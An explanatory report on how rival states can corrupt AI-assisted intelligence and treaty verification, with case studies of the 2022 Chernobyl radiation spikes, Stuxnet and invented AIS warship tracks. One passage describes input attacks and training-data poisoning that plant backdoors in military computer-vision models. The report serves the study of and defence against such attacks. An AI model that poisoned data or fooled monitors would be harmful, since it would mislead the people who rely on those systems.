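# How rival states can corrupt AI-driven intelligence and treaty verification

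## How states watch each other by machine, and where the evidence can be corrupted

States watch one another's armed forces to get warning of an attack and to check that rivals keep to agreements such as limits on missiles. They use satellites, aircraft, radar, radio receivers and inspectors, and computers now do much of the first sorting of the information collected. A rival that knows how this monitoring works can interfere with it.

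Transparency here means a state's ability to see what another state is doing, whether or not the other consents, though diplomats often use the word only for openness that a state chooses. Verification is checking whether a state keeps to an agreement. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, sets a modest standard for verification, which is a reasonable chance of catching a militarily significant violation in time to act. Verification can deter cheating even when detection is far from certain, because a state that cheats cannot be sure its violation will stay hidden.

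States now rely less on treaties to watch each other, which leaves more of the monitoring to satellites and other means that need nobody's permission. New START, which limited US and Russian nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026, and Global Security Review, an online journal, notes concern that uncertainty about those forces could cause instability. New binding agreements are also getting harder to negotiate, according to UNIDIR's *Nuclear disarmament verification*.

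Their accuracy matters more when attack is stronger than defence. If defence is stronger, a state that misreads its neighbour can usually recover, because the attacker still has to fight through fortifications or across a long distance. If attack is stronger, especially if missiles can destroy a state's forces before they leave the ground, the state can't count on blocking an attack and depends on detecting it early. Unambiguous evidence may come only when the missiles arrive, so the state is under pressure to act on ambiguous signs.

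In a passage that the blog Isegoria reproduces, the economist Thomas Schelling described two ways nuclear powers can deal with the threat of surprise attack. A state can use radar, satellites and alarms to prevent surprise, or it can build forces that would survive the attack. A state that relies on alarms depends on a sensor reading for its survival, while one whose forces can survive an attack has time to find out whether an alarm was real.

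### Maven Smart System

In October 1962, American photo interpreters found Soviet missiles in Cuba, which gave the president thirteen days to act, according to *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026). Pierson is a former head of analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery for the US government. Satellites now collect more images than people can review. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by Maxar's chief technology officer that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day's images from the company's satellites.

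The main American system is Maven Smart System, software that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents onto one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models, which learn to recognise objects from example images, mark possible targets on the screen with yellow boxes. A user can check a target's label, compare the weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same interface.

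Every US combatant command uses Maven, and commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes, complete with detections, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September. The Pentagon's chief AI officer credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The strike count measures speed but doesn't show how many detections were wrong.

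Other states work in a similar way. Pierson writes that in the South China Sea, China combines satellite images, coastal sensors and the radio signals that ships send to report their identity and position, and uses software to flag unusual movements. Israel uses automated detection to direct its analysts to new activity. Pierson wants machines to normally make the first pass, with manual scanning as the exception and people responsible for judging what a detection means. An analyst who reviews the machine's detections has a fair chance of rejecting a false one, but is much less likely to notice a missing one, because nobody is looking at the rest of the image.

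### From the scene to the decision

*Satellite warriors*, an article from the optics society SPIE, describes how the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis and colleagues in California studied images from a commercial radar satellite just before Russia's full invasion of Ukraine. On February 23, 2022, they noticed armoured vehicles lining up near Belgorod, a Russian city close to the border, and one of them soon found a TikTok video of the vehicles. The observation was correct, but it passed through several people and machines, and a military version would pass through more.

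The evidence starts with the scene at a site controlled by the host, the state under observation, which may want to cheat. The host can cover tanks or set out dummies. Russia and Ukraine have both used inflatable and wooden equipment, and Russia has painted the outlines of bombers onto runways, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. These deceptions don't require hacking, and they can make the conclusion false even if every later step works perfectly.

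The next target is the sensor, which a rival can blind or spoof. Spoofing means feeding a sensor or data network false signals that look genuine, such as a radio transmission that reports a ship where there is none. A good fake has to suit the instrument. In 1999, Serbian troops added pans of warm water to their decoys so that NATO's infrared sensors would register heat as well as shape, according to the news site Breaking Defense. A dummy that looks like a tank to the eye can look like something else in a radar image, according to ICEYE's *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys*, though ICEYE sells radar images and has a commercial interest in this claim.

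The image then travels over a data link to a ground station and on through networks and company servers. An intruder could alter it along the way, delete it or replace it with an old one. Authentication protects this step by proving that data came from a given device and that nobody altered it in transit. It doesn't protect the earlier steps, since an authentic photograph of an inflatable tank passes the test. Delay can also matter, even without an intruder. Planet, a satellite company, announced during the war with Iran that it would hold back images of parts of the Middle East for 14 days.

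Lewis's group pored over the pictures themselves, but in a system like Maven a trained model examines them first. This creates two weaknesses, which *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, distinguishes. In an input attack, the rival changes what goes into the finished model so that it errs, perhaps by putting a printed pattern on a vehicle. In a poisoning attack, the rival corrupts the material from which the model learns. This can leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger. Brian Sadler, a US Army scientist, told Breaking Defense that a rival who merely knew what was in the training data could devise ways to fool the system. Frequent retraining, which Pierson recommends, helps against new camouflage, but each round also gives rivals another chance to corrupt the training data.

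Analysts are harder to corrupt directly, but an attacker can wear them down. A flood of false detections may lead operators to distrust a system or switch it off, which the Belfer Center report lists as an attacker's goal in its own right. Analysts also rely on outside material, as Lewis's group did with TikTok. Such material is a useful check only if it is independent, meaning that the same manipulation would not also corrupt it. The TikTok video would have exposed a forged satellite image, but it would have been much less useful against a column of convincing dummies, because a passer-by could have filmed those too. Outside material may also be getting less reliable. Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, warns that AI agents can fill the internet with invented posts, videos and satellite images, which military systems then draw on.

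The observation may be only one line in a briefing by the time it reaches a leader. Pierson writes that American agencies have little settled doctrine on how finished intelligence should convey a model's confidence score or uncertainty, so a detection that began as a probable match can easily end up reported as fact. At this point a rival's best tool is timing, because a false reading that a week of checking would expose may only need to be believed for an hour.

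The public is at the end of the chain, and a rival can reach it without tampering with any earlier stage by publishing synthetic media, which are images, video or audio made or altered with AI and presented as a record of real events. The damage extends beyond the people who believe a given fake. The Federation of American Scientists points out in *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* that if any satellite picture might be a forgery, outside analysts lose one of their best means of challenging what governments say.

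### Hiding something real, inventing something false

All of these methods aim to make the monitor either miss something real or report something that isn't there. A state cheating on a treaty usually wants the monitor to miss something, and UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that a violator may even use the inspection system itself to obtain a "clean bill of health". A false alarm suits a state that wants to look stronger than it is, or a third party that wants two others to fight. Schelling (2005) wrote in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, that the United States and the Soviet Union had a common interest in not letting a third party provoke them into war.

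One operation can make an enemy see a false threat and neglect a real one. In 1944 the Allies set out inflatable tanks across the Channel from the Pas de Calais. German reconnaissance reported an army that did not exist, and the German command left Normandy, where the Allies landed, under-fortified.

Two numbers describe how well a monitor does. Take 100 sites, of which 10 hide a banned missile and 90 do not.

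| | 10 sites with a missile | 90 sites without |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor signals | 8 | 9 |
| Monitor stays silent | 2 | 81 |

The hit rate is how often the monitor raises an alarm when there is a violation, here 8 times in 10. The false alarm rate is how often it raises one when there is no violation, here 9 times in 90, or 1 in 10. More than half of the 17 alarms are still false, because most sites are clean. Making the monitor more sensitive doesn't solve this, because it usually raises both rates.

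If the host now covers three of the missiles that the monitor would have caught, the hit rate drops to 5 in 10. If someone else plants false signals at 18 clean sites, the false alarm rate triples to 27 in 90. The operators may not know that either has happened. They measured their rates in trials, probably with nobody working hard to fool the equipment, and they go on trusting the old figures. This is false confidence, which means believing a monitor's reading more than its true reliability warrants.

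In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) used a simple model to argue that a verification system with more ambiguous results can still be better at deterring violations and avoiding false alarms. On this argument, American officials were applying the wrong standard when they wanted systems that gave unambiguous evidence about Soviet compliance.

### Telling deception from other failures

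If the radar image of Belgorod had shown an empty road, the cause could have been Russian camouflage, a faulty satellite, or a tired analyst looking at the wrong road, and the picture alone might not have settled which. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* lists accident and false alarm separately from attacks set off by somebody's mischief, a distinction that matters in practice because the remedies differ. A spare satellite of the same type is a good remedy for a breakdown, as is a second reader for an honest mistake. Neither helps much against a host who has studied that type of satellite and knows what its images look like to a reader, so guarding against deception requires an independent source.

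A false reading alone is not evidence of an attack. A finding of deception also requires that someone had the means to produce the reading, and that some feature of it is hard to explain as a breakdown or an honest mistake. Even then, the culprit may remain unknown. A mistaken finding is dangerous because hostile states tend to assume the worst of each other. UNIDIR and VERTIC note that even a small or unintentional violation can look threatening between enemies, and an ordinary malfunction presumably could too.

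A government that misleads its own public is a separate case. The evidence may reach the leader intact, and the leader then overstates it or makes something up, perhaps as a pretext for war (a real or invented act that a government uses to justify force). No rival has corrupted anything, and a better sensor would not have helped, but outsiders with access to the underlying data might have exposed the deception.

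### Worse than nothing?

Schelling asked in 1960 whether one should wish for warning systems so good that false alarms were virtually impossible, or so poor that nobody would be tempted to rely on them. Systems that a rival can corrupt fall in between, because they are good enough that states trust them and the rival can abuse that trust.

The case for keeping these monitoring systems is that even weak monitoring makes cheating riskier, and that a state without any falls back on rumour and worst-case guesses, which can also start wars. But a corrupted monitor can lead a state to believe it is safe when it isn't, or produce what looks like proof of an attack that nobody has launched. Whether monitoring that a rival can corrupt is worse than none depends on facts that vary by case, such as how hard the manipulation was, how long it lasted before someone exposed it, and whether anyone acted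 on the false reading in the meantime.

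## False sensor readings: the Chernobyl radiation spikes of 2022

On the evening of February 24, 2022, a few hours after Russian troops seized the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in northern Ukraine, detectors in the surrounding exclusion zone began reporting sharp rises in radiation. The zone is 2,600 square kilometres of mostly empty land contaminated by the 1986 reactor accident. The readings, which alarmed people across Europe, were almost certainly false, but nobody has proved that someone fabricated them, let alone who did it.

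*What Really Happened in Chernobyl During the Beginning of the Russian Invasion?*, by the independent security researcher Ruben Santamarta, describes the zone's main radiation monitoring network. It had at least 66 battery-powered detectors, each with two Geiger-Müller tubes to count gamma rays. Once an hour, each detector sent its average reading by radio to a base station in the town of Chernobyl. If the level passed a threshold set for that site, the detector switched to sending every two minutes. A server in the town processed the readings, and Ecocentre, the state enterprise that ran the network, put them on a public map. The readings are in microsieverts per hour (µSv/h), the radiation dose a person at the spot would receive each hour.

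### The night of the spikes

Russian troops entered the zone at about 11:00 local time and held the plant by 17:00. Until then, Ukraine's nuclear regulator had noticed no change in radiation. The regulator says it lost control of the zone's nuclear sites at 20:30. Ten minutes later, seven detectors reported spikes. Over the next 14 hours, by Santamarta's count, 42 detectors reported 63 spikes, mostly in batches within the same minute.

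| Time (February 24–25) | Spikes | Highest reading (µSv/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 20:40 | 7 | 8.8 |
| 21:50 | 10 | 65.5 |
| 22:20 | 9 | 8.6 |
| 23:05 | 1 | 7.3 |
| 23:30 | 6 | 8.0 |
| 23:50 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 00:01 to 00:20 (four separate times) | 5 | 10.2 |
| 09:20 | 10 | 60.5 |
| 10:40 | 9 | 93.0 |
| 10:50 | 1 | 32.3 |

The highest reading came from DGS-2, a detector at the Chernobyl plant that normally showed less than 8 µSv/h. For comparison, a month after the 2011 Fukushima accident, the highest level within 80 km of that plant, outside its grounds, was 91 µSv/h. The largest relative jump was at Ladyzhychi, about 30 km southeast of the Chernobyl plant, where one reading was 576 times the normal level (Wood, Beresford and colleagues, 2023, *Chornobyl radiation spikes are not due to military vehicles disturbing soil*).

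Wood and colleagues counted 39 detectors with spikes, using SaveEcoBot, a public archive of the map's data. Santamarta found three more in a second archive, which would explain the difference between the two counts. The two analyses also disagree about when a site called Chapaevka recorded roughly 3.3 µSv/h on February 24. Santamarta puts the reading at 23:30, while Wood and colleagues put it at 12:30. The earlier time would mean that the spikes began before Russian forces captured the plant.

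Most of the spikes are single readings, so nobody can say how long they lasted. Of the 39 detectors, 30 stopped reporting immediately afterwards. The other nine returned to normal within three hours and then stopped reporting too. The map kept showing each detector's last value, marked with a red dot, so one high reading could look like an emergency that lasted all night. All updates stopped after 10:50 on February 25. When 55 detectors resumed reporting between February 28 and March 2, all showed normal levels.

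### How the readings reached the IAEA

Ukraine's parliament used the map to warn of the rise in radiation on the morning of February 25. It said the occupation made it impossible to establish the cause, according to the notice reproduced in Militarnyi's *In the Chernobyl exclusion zone, which was previously occupied by Russian troops* (2022). But within an hour, the regulator said Ecocentre's experts connected the rise with heavy military vehicles churning up contaminated soil.

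According to Wood and colleagues, news organisations and scientists widely repeated this explanation without trying to validate it. BBC News' *Chernobyl* (2022) did quote a professor who thought a repeat of the 1986 disaster extremely unlikely. SaveDnipro, the organisation behind SaveEcoBot, presents the spikes as real radiation in *Stop Nuclear Terrorism*, its online account of the occupation.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that monitors nuclear facilities, normally received the detectors' data automatically. That feed stopped on February 24, although the public map kept updating. The agency then depended on the regulator, which sent it readings from only six detectors, the highest being 9.46 µSv/h. The IAEA's *Update 1* (2022), posted on the afternoon of February 25, repeated that figure, and the agency judged the levels posed no danger to the public.

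By then the public map had been showing 93 for hours. The journalist Kim Zetter (2023), in *Radiation Spikes at Chernobyl*, quotes a Finnish radiation inspector who says that levels above 100 for more than 48 hours normally trigger an evacuation. The IAEA did not answer her questions about why it had left out the higher numbers. Its reassurance was probably correct, but the handful of readings behind it were probably false. One of the six is also odd because the regulator reported 3.46 µSv/h at Yanov Station while the public map showed an ordinary 0.6.

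Some specialists had doubts from the start. France's radiation safety institute, which uses the same detectors across France, found no coherent explanation and suggested a technical malfunction. Safecast, an independent monitoring group, was also puzzled, though it leaned towards the dust explanation.

### Santamarta's case for fabrication

Santamarta's first argument is based on the detectors' locations. Some of the seven detectors that spiked at 20:40 were more than 40 km apart, while detectors between them reported nothing unusual. A cloud of dust or a leak would affect neighbouring detectors first. This argument is good for the evening spikes but weaker for the next morning, when the highest readings appeared. Wood and colleagues point out that every detector without a spike had gone offline by 01:00, so nobody knows what those detectors would have shown at 09:20 or 10:40.

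The timing of the spikes is harder to explain. Detectors spread over a large area should react at different times as vehicles pass each one, yet all 63 spikes fall on just 13 timestamps. Some spikes also came many hours after the troops. Vilcha, one of the two entry points for Russian troops, had no spike until after midnight, more than 12 hours after they arrived. The spike at Kopachi came about 18 hours after a camera had filmed a convoy nearby.

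The silence after the spikes is suspicious because these detectors should send more data in an emergency. In November 2020, Ecocentre exposed some of them to a strong radioactive source as a test. One reached 124 µSv/h, higher than any reading in 2022, and, as designed, it sent readings every few minutes. During the invasion, most detectors with a spike sent one high reading and then either sent nothing more or sent a second, higher reading hours later. Power cuts can't explain this, since the detectors run on batteries.

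The readings also returned to normal. *Seeing Through the Invisible*, Santamarta's 2023 slides for the Black Hat security conference, gives the full sequence for a detector called Pozharne Depo. It showed 1.76 µSv/h at 20:00, 8.79 at 20:40, and exactly 1.76 again at 21:00. It then jumped to 9.46 at 21:50 and 32.3 the next morning, and by March 1 it was back at 1.74. Radioactive dust falls to the ground and goes on emitting gamma rays, so an influx large enough to multiply the reading by 18 should have left the site more radioactive than before.

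The best independent check comes from the power plant's own detectors, which a different state enterprise runs. They showed normal levels while Ecocentre's nearby detectors reported spikes. Ukrainian staff reportedly never left the control room for the plant's network, whereas Ecocentre's offices in the town were in disorder after workers evacuated.

Santamarta concludes that someone probably manipulated the data on Ecocentre's server. A fairly simple program could have inserted high values and kept the real readings from reaching the map, which would make the detectors seem to go offline. He also considered a fake radio signal, having shown in 2017 how to forge readings from another manufacturer's detectors, but thought it too complicated and prone to error. If he is right, the detectors were working correctly. Had each one authenticated its readings, as treaty inspectors' sensors do, values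 invented on the server would have failed the check.

Santamarta and a colleague searched for a malicious program and found none, so the case rests on patterns in the published numbers. Two stations, Chapaevka and Kvartal, had been publishing identical readings since December 2020, probably because of a configuration mistake. Santamarta considers it significant that they diverged during the spikes (his text and his table disagree about which spiked first). But the identical readings also show that the system had published wrong numbers for at least one site for 14 months with no attacker involved. It would be a strange coincidence if a software fault on the server, perhaps set off by the chaos of that day, caused the spikes, but the published data don't exclude it.

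### Could it have been dust?

Wood and colleagues calculated how far dust could change a detector's reading. Most of the normal reading comes from caesium-137 in the top few centimetres of the surrounding soil. Vehicles that churn up this soil add no new caesium, but they bring some of it closer to the detector and uncover the layer below.

Their model assumes that the top 3 cm of soil, over a circle 50 metres in radius, rises into the lowest 2 metres of air and stays there for an hour. That is far more dust than a dust storm produces. It also ignores the fact that airborne soil would block some of the gamma rays. Even so, the reading rises to only 2.2 times normal, or 3 times if the detector stands on a concrete base. When the model includes this blocking, the reading doesn't rise at all. A few of the smallest spikes, at around 3 times normal, are close to the limit, but the Ladyzhychi spike,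 at 576 times normal, is far above it. Santamarta and the British team disagree about how damp the ground was that day, but this matters little because the model's assumptions are so generous to the dust explanation.

In April 2020, the largest fires ever recorded in the zone burned about a third of its Ukrainian part and sent caesium as far as Kyiv, but the same detectors showed nothing abnormal. Santamarta uses the fires to check one station, Buryakovka, where dust would have had to add 50 µSv/h to explain the 2022 spike. From the IAEA's later measurements of soil and dust near Russian trenches, he estimates that the vehicles could have put about 0.03 becquerels of caesium into each cubic metre of air (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). During the fires, filters at another station caught about 0.01 becquerels per cubic metre, and the highest reading there that year was 1.5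 µSv/h. Three times as much caesium in the air can't plausibly explain a reading more than thirty times as high.

The regulator eventually gave up its dust explanation. In *Ukraine's nuclear regulator confirms Chernobyl's post-invasion radiation spikes had an 'abnormal origin'*, Santamarta describes a survey that the regulator and its technical support organisation led with Norwegian funding. Between June and December 2022, an international team measured radiation on the ground across the zone, which Russian troops had mined. The team visited places where detectors had reported spikes and found essentially the same levels as before the invasion. Its paper, published in September 2023, calls the dust explanation "barely plausible" and does not identify another cause.

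The survey, done months later, counts against any explanation that involves radioactive material from elsewhere, such as a leak at the plant or a drifting cloud. It couldn't measure what had been in the air in February or, on its own, rule out that vehicles had stirred up local soil that then settled back in place. The calculation by Wood and colleagues addresses the local soil, so together the two make dust a very unlikely explanation. But they don't distinguish fabrication from a radio problem or a software fault, because one would expect clean ground in all three cases.

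### Radio interference and lost signals

Military radar and jammers can disturb electronics, and there were plenty of both in the area. If they had disturbed the detectors directly, however, neighbouring detectors should have reacted together, and other radiation networks in Ukraine near the fighting should have reacted too. Wood and colleagues saw neither effect. They add that Ladyzhychi lies on a minor road that leads to only one other place, so there was no obvious reason for much military activity there. Santamarta argues that a transmitter would have needed enormous power and precision to produce believable pulses in selected tubes tens of kilometres apart. The detectors also flag a reading when both tubes pulse suspiciously at the same moment, but the public map didn't include these flags, so nobody can check them.

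Wood and colleagues think it more likely that military activity disrupted the base station's reception of the radio signals. Such disruption wouldn't necessarily produce a geographical pattern. It might also explain why the detector at Slavutych, which has a cable connection from an older network, reported no spike. But Slavutych is well outside the zone, so one normal reading there is weak evidence for this explanation.

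Disrupted reception accounts well for the silences but much less convincingly for the high values, because Wood and colleagues don't explain how a lost or garbled message would turn into a believable reading. The radio system is digital and uses checksums, short codes that let a receiver detect and reject damaged messages. Random interference would have had to alter dozens of readings, always upwards, produce a valid code each time and give distant detectors the same timestamp. Of the explanations proposed, tampering on the server fits the data best, but that is a judgement about patterns, and the evidence that could test it no longer exists.

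### The records that could have settled it

Each detector stored its own readings, which were the most valuable evidence. If someone had altered the data on the server, the detectors would still have held normal values for the minutes of the spikes. If interference had disturbed the tubes, the detectors would have held high values, probably with the warning flag. Bad reception would also have left normal values in the detectors, so their memory alone could not have distinguished it from tampering, but the server's files might have.

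The memory holds 12,800 records and then overwrites the oldest. At one record an hour, it fills in about 533 days, so the readings from February 2022 could have survived until roughly August 2023. The survey team was at some of the sites in the second half of 2022, when a technician could still have copied the readings through an infrared port. Santamarta knows of no attempt to do so. He presented his findings at Black Hat in August 2023, around the time the readings would have been overwritten at that rate.

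The server disappeared during the occupation. Ukrainian officials first said the whole machine was missing, but one later told Zetter that Russian soldiers had mostly taken hard drives and scattered the other parts. The looting went well beyond the server. SocPortal's *The Chernobyl Zone*, citing the Washington Post, lists 698 stolen computers, 1,500 dosimeters and almost all the fire extinguishers. The drives may therefore have been ordinary loot, even though their theft looks like the removal of evidence.

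Fourteen of the stations also had air filters, which a laboratory could have tested for caesium. Staff used to collect the filters about once a week, but apparently couldn't during the occupation, and afterwards mines made the trip dangerous. Zetter could not establish whether anyone ever retrieved them.

Zetter writes that both Russia and Ukraine had access to the server and a motive to falsify the readings. Russia was claiming that Ukraine was building a dirty bomb at Chernobyl, and high readings would have supported that claim. Ukraine could have wanted to alarm Western governments or to influence where Russian soldiers went. She presents both explanations as speculation, and nothing in the data favours one over the other. The Ukrainian agency in charge of the zone told her it would consider an investigation only after the war.

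### Cheaper scares

Repairmen and other insiders can also attack a radiation network. *I'll have a Gamma Frappuccino, please* (Santamarta, 2022) discusses a Spanish case in which two disgruntled former workers allegedly sabotaged more than 300 monitors of the national network, partly by using a Starbucks's free Wi-Fi. The two were caught, but nobody has been caught for the Chernobyl spikes, which may not have been an attack.

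Santamarta's *Addressing the Exploitation of Radiation Fear* examines two more recent scares, from December 2024, that were even easier to produce. During a wave of drone sightings in the United States, false radiation spikes appeared on a public map to which owners of cheap Geiger counters upload their readings. Anyone could register and submit made-up readings. Impersonating an existing station apparently required only two identification numbers, both visible on the map.

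The other scare was based on genuine data. After Israel bombed a weapons depot in Syria, official monitors in Cyprus recorded brief rises in radiation, and a social media account presented them as evidence of a nuclear bomb. Santamarta compared the readings with a week of weather records and found that they rose whenever it rained, because rain brings natural radioactive particles down towards the detectors. No security measure on the Cypriot network would have prevented the scare, since the readings were accurate.

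Chernobyl's monitors were back in use for a real emergency in 2026, when a fire broke out in the zone on May 7 and spread in places over more than a thousand hectares, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's Interior Ministry comments on radiation* (2026). Ukrinform's *Fire in Chornobyl exclusion zone currently poses no radiation threat* reports that the regulator modelled how smoke might affect radiation levels and compared the results with gamma measurements. The same comparison in 2022 would have raised doubts about that year's spikes within hours.

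### Stuxnet and false normality

Stuxnet made abnormal conditions look normal, the opposite of what someone may have done at Chernobyl. The malware, widely believed to be the work of the United States and Israel, sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in the years before its discovery in 2010. It took over the controllers that ran the centrifuges and recorded readings from normal operation, then played them back to the operators while it drove the machines outside their safe limits. The readings looked right because they were genuine, but they were out of date.

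False alarms are easier to discover than false normal readings because they give people a reason to check. Physicists in several countries questioned the Chernobyl spikes within days, and Ukraine's regulator later sent people to take measurements on the ground. At Natanz, operators could see that centrifuges were breaking, but the normal readings on their screens misled them about the cause. A Belarusian antivirus company found the malware responsible when it examined a customer's malfunctioning computers in Iran.

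False alarms and false normal readings call for different defences. Someone who receives an alarm can usually check it against a second source afterwards, if there is time before a decision. A false normal reading gives no one a reason to check, so the second source has to be running already. It also has to be independent, so a second screen fed by the same controller is not enough.

If Santamarta is right about the server, the program that put false spikes on the map was also holding back real readings. Whoever controlled it could just as easily have hidden a real leak by showing normal readings for a night, leaving no strange pattern to study.

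## Invented ship movements: the false warship tracks of 2020 and 2021

Anyone who invented the Chernobyl readings probably needed access to a particular server. Inventing a ship's voyage is much easier, because the system that tracks most of the world's large ships cannot check who sent a message. In 2020 and 2021, somebody used this weakness to show warships on voyages they never made, including several into waters that Russia claims.

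### The Automatic Identification System

Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed in short radio messages. Engineers designed it in the 1990s to prevent accidents at sea. An international convention requires it on passenger ships and on ships of 300 gross tons or more that sail internationally. Warships are exempt, but many broadcast anyway in busy waters, and the US Navy has done so more often since two serious collisions in 2017. The position normally comes from the ship's GPS receiver. Each transmitter has a nine-digit number that lets observers follow the same ship over time.

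A broadcast carries about 20 to 30 nautical miles to other ships and to antennas on shore, and satellites can pick it up too. Websites such as MarineTraffic collect messages from many antennas and show the ships on a public map. Regulators, oil traders, journalists and intelligence analysts now use these data for purposes the designers never planned.

According to Kessler and Zorri's *AIS Spoofing*, an AIS message carries no proof of who sent it, no record of when it was sent, and no signature that would reveal a later change, and the system does not check whether the reported position is true. Anyone who can transmit a correctly formatted message can therefore impersonate any ship.

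A forger may not need a transmitter, because some tracking sites accept data from outside contributors. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes groups of yachts that appeared hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic, apparently picked up by antennas on shore, which rarely receive signals from more than 60 miles away. The yachts came from a website that ran simulated races, and somebody had fed their made-up positions into a public tracking site. Nobody broadcast a false signal, so no real sailor was in danger. But tracking sites pass their data to other companies, so an invented yacht can end up in a paid monitoring service.

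A ship's position on the map can be wrong for several reasons, which leave different traces.

| Cause | What observers see | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty transmitter | A ship in an impossible place, such as the Himalayas | Nobody |
| Interference with satellite navigation | Many ships in one area jump at once, often into circles | Mostly armed forces |
| False position broadcast by the crew | A real ship is missing from its reported position and is somewhere else | Shipowners hiding a voyage |
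| Wholly invented track | A plausible voyage, while the real ship may not be broadcasting at all | Unknown in the naval cases |

### Bergman's search for false warships

On February 4 and 5, 2021, AIS showed nine Swedish Navy ships apparently on manoeuvres south of Karlskrona, but the navy said the positions were false. Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst for the environmental groups Global Fishing Watch and SkyTruth, learned of the tracks from a Swedish newspaper and at first couldn't tell them from real ones. He then found a pattern specific to the false tracks in the parts of AIS messages that maps don't display, which include information ships exchange to coordinate their transmissions. His account doesn't specify the pattern, which makes it harder for forgers to correct the pattern but also harder for outsiders to check his finding.

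Bergman then searched the global AIS records by computer for the same pattern. The pattern appeared in the tracks of nearly 100 vessels, almost all of them naval, between August 27, 2020 and July 15, 2021. Only antennas on land had received these stretches of track, which suggests that someone added them to the data on shore, though satellites also miss many real broadcasts in crowded European waters.

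The pattern could still have been a quirk of naval equipment, so Bergman needed evidence from outside AIS. He used free images from two European Space Agency satellite missions. Sentinel-1 covers each place in Europe about every other day, and its radar works through cloud and reliably detects ships longer than 50 metres. Sentinel-2 takes optical images, which show more detail but are less frequent and blocked by cloud. When an image matched the place and time of a suspicious stretch of track, he checked it for the ship.

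He was able to do this for 15 ships from seven countries, and none was where AIS placed it. He also checked the same ships at times when their broadcasts looked normal, and each time a vessel was in the right place, so the satellites could detect these ships when they were there.

The other 80 or so remain suspected cases. Most of them are probably false too, since they went unconfirmed mainly because no satellite passed at the right moment. But the search could find only tracks made in the same way as the Swedish ones, so the count would miss any made with different software.

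### The *Bruce C. Heezen*

According to AIS data, the USNS *Bruce C. Heezen*, a 100-metre American naval survey ship, crossed the North Sea and entered the Baltic between September 17 and 23, 2020. The suspicious pattern appeared throughout this track.

Before testing such a track, Bergman had to know that the transmitter number belonged to the ship. Warships usually leave their names out of their broadcasts, but ship-spotters photograph them in port and post the pictures online. If a transmitter's track matches the dates and places of a ship's photographed port visits, the transmitter very likely belongs to that ship.

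He then marked the *Heezen*'s AIS position on a Sentinel-1 radar image taken at the same moment on September 18, and found no ship there. The image clearly showed two Norwegian fishing trawlers nearby, 35 and 27 metres long, so neither rough seas nor a weak radar signal can explain why a ship three times as long was missing.

On September 27, a broadcast without the pattern put the *Heezen* off Virginia, shortly before it docked at Norfolk. To get there from the Baltic in four days, the ship would have had to average more than 30 knots across the Atlantic, far faster than a survey ship can go.

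The radar image is the better evidence because it is independent of AIS, but it proves only that the ship was absent from one place at one moment. The Virginia position covers the rest of the voyage, though it also comes from AIS, and Bergman trusts it partly because it lacks the pattern found in the false tracks.

The most conspicuous false track put the British aircraft carrier HMS *Queen Elizabeth* about 20 miles off Ireland on September 17, 2020, with five other British, Dutch and Belgian warships. A Sentinel-2 image from that day showed none of the six, and photographs and news reports placed them in port elsewhere. The evidence is weaker for the destroyer USS *Roosevelt*. On November 26, 2020, AIS showed it four nautical miles inside Russian waters near Kaliningrad, but the track was too short to coincide with any satellite image. Bergman considers it false because of the pattern and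 because a real intrusion would probably have caused a public row.

### HMS *Defender* and HNLMS *Evertsen*

The British destroyer HMS *Defender* and the Dutch frigate HNLMS *Evertsen* arrived in Odessa, Ukraine, on June 18, 2021. Russian warships had been monitoring them during exercises in the Black Sea, according to RNT Foundation's *Positions of Two NATO Ships Were Falsified*, which reproduces a report by USNI News, a naval news service. That night, MarineTraffic showed both ships leaving port for Sevastopol, a Russian naval base in occupied Crimea. In the early hours of June 19, it showed them within two nautical miles of the base.

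The ships were still in Odessa, some 180 miles away. A live webcam in the harbour showed them there the entire time, as The War Zone's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites* recounts. The false positions reached MarineTraffic through a receiving station at Chornomorsk, near Odessa, and also appeared on other tracking sites. Kessler and Zorri note that the supposed course to Sevastopol was remarkably straight. Bergman later found that the track had a distinctive pattern similar to the one in the Baltic.

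On June 23, *Defender* really did sail past Crimea, through waters that Britain regards as Ukrainian. Navies make such passages because a claim that nobody challenges can eventually gain legal force, according to *The UK and Russia as Aggressor and Defender*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute. The destroyer followed a recognised shipping lane, went about 1.8 nautical miles inside the 12-mile limit and kept its AIS on. Russia said it had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path. Britain denied this, and a BBC crew was on board. The next day, according to the Dutch navy, Russian fighter jets harassed the *Evertsen* in international waters.

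Less than a week later, on June 29, tracking sites showed the destroyer USS *Ross* five miles off Crimea with a Ukrainian patrol boat. A webcam again showed the ship in Odessa, and the US Navy confirmed that it had been in port since June 27. This time the false voyage may have made the news in Russia. A 2021 news report, *U.S. Navy dismisses Russian media claims its warship approached Crimea*, describes the American denial. Russian journalists may have relied on the false track or got the story from somewhere else.

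### What a false track could have justified

Without the webcam, the evidence that *Defender* had stayed in Odessa would have come mainly from Britain, the Netherlands and Ukraine, the governments Russia would have accused of lying. A satellite image might have settled the matter, but only if a satellite had passed overhead during the few hours of the false voyage.

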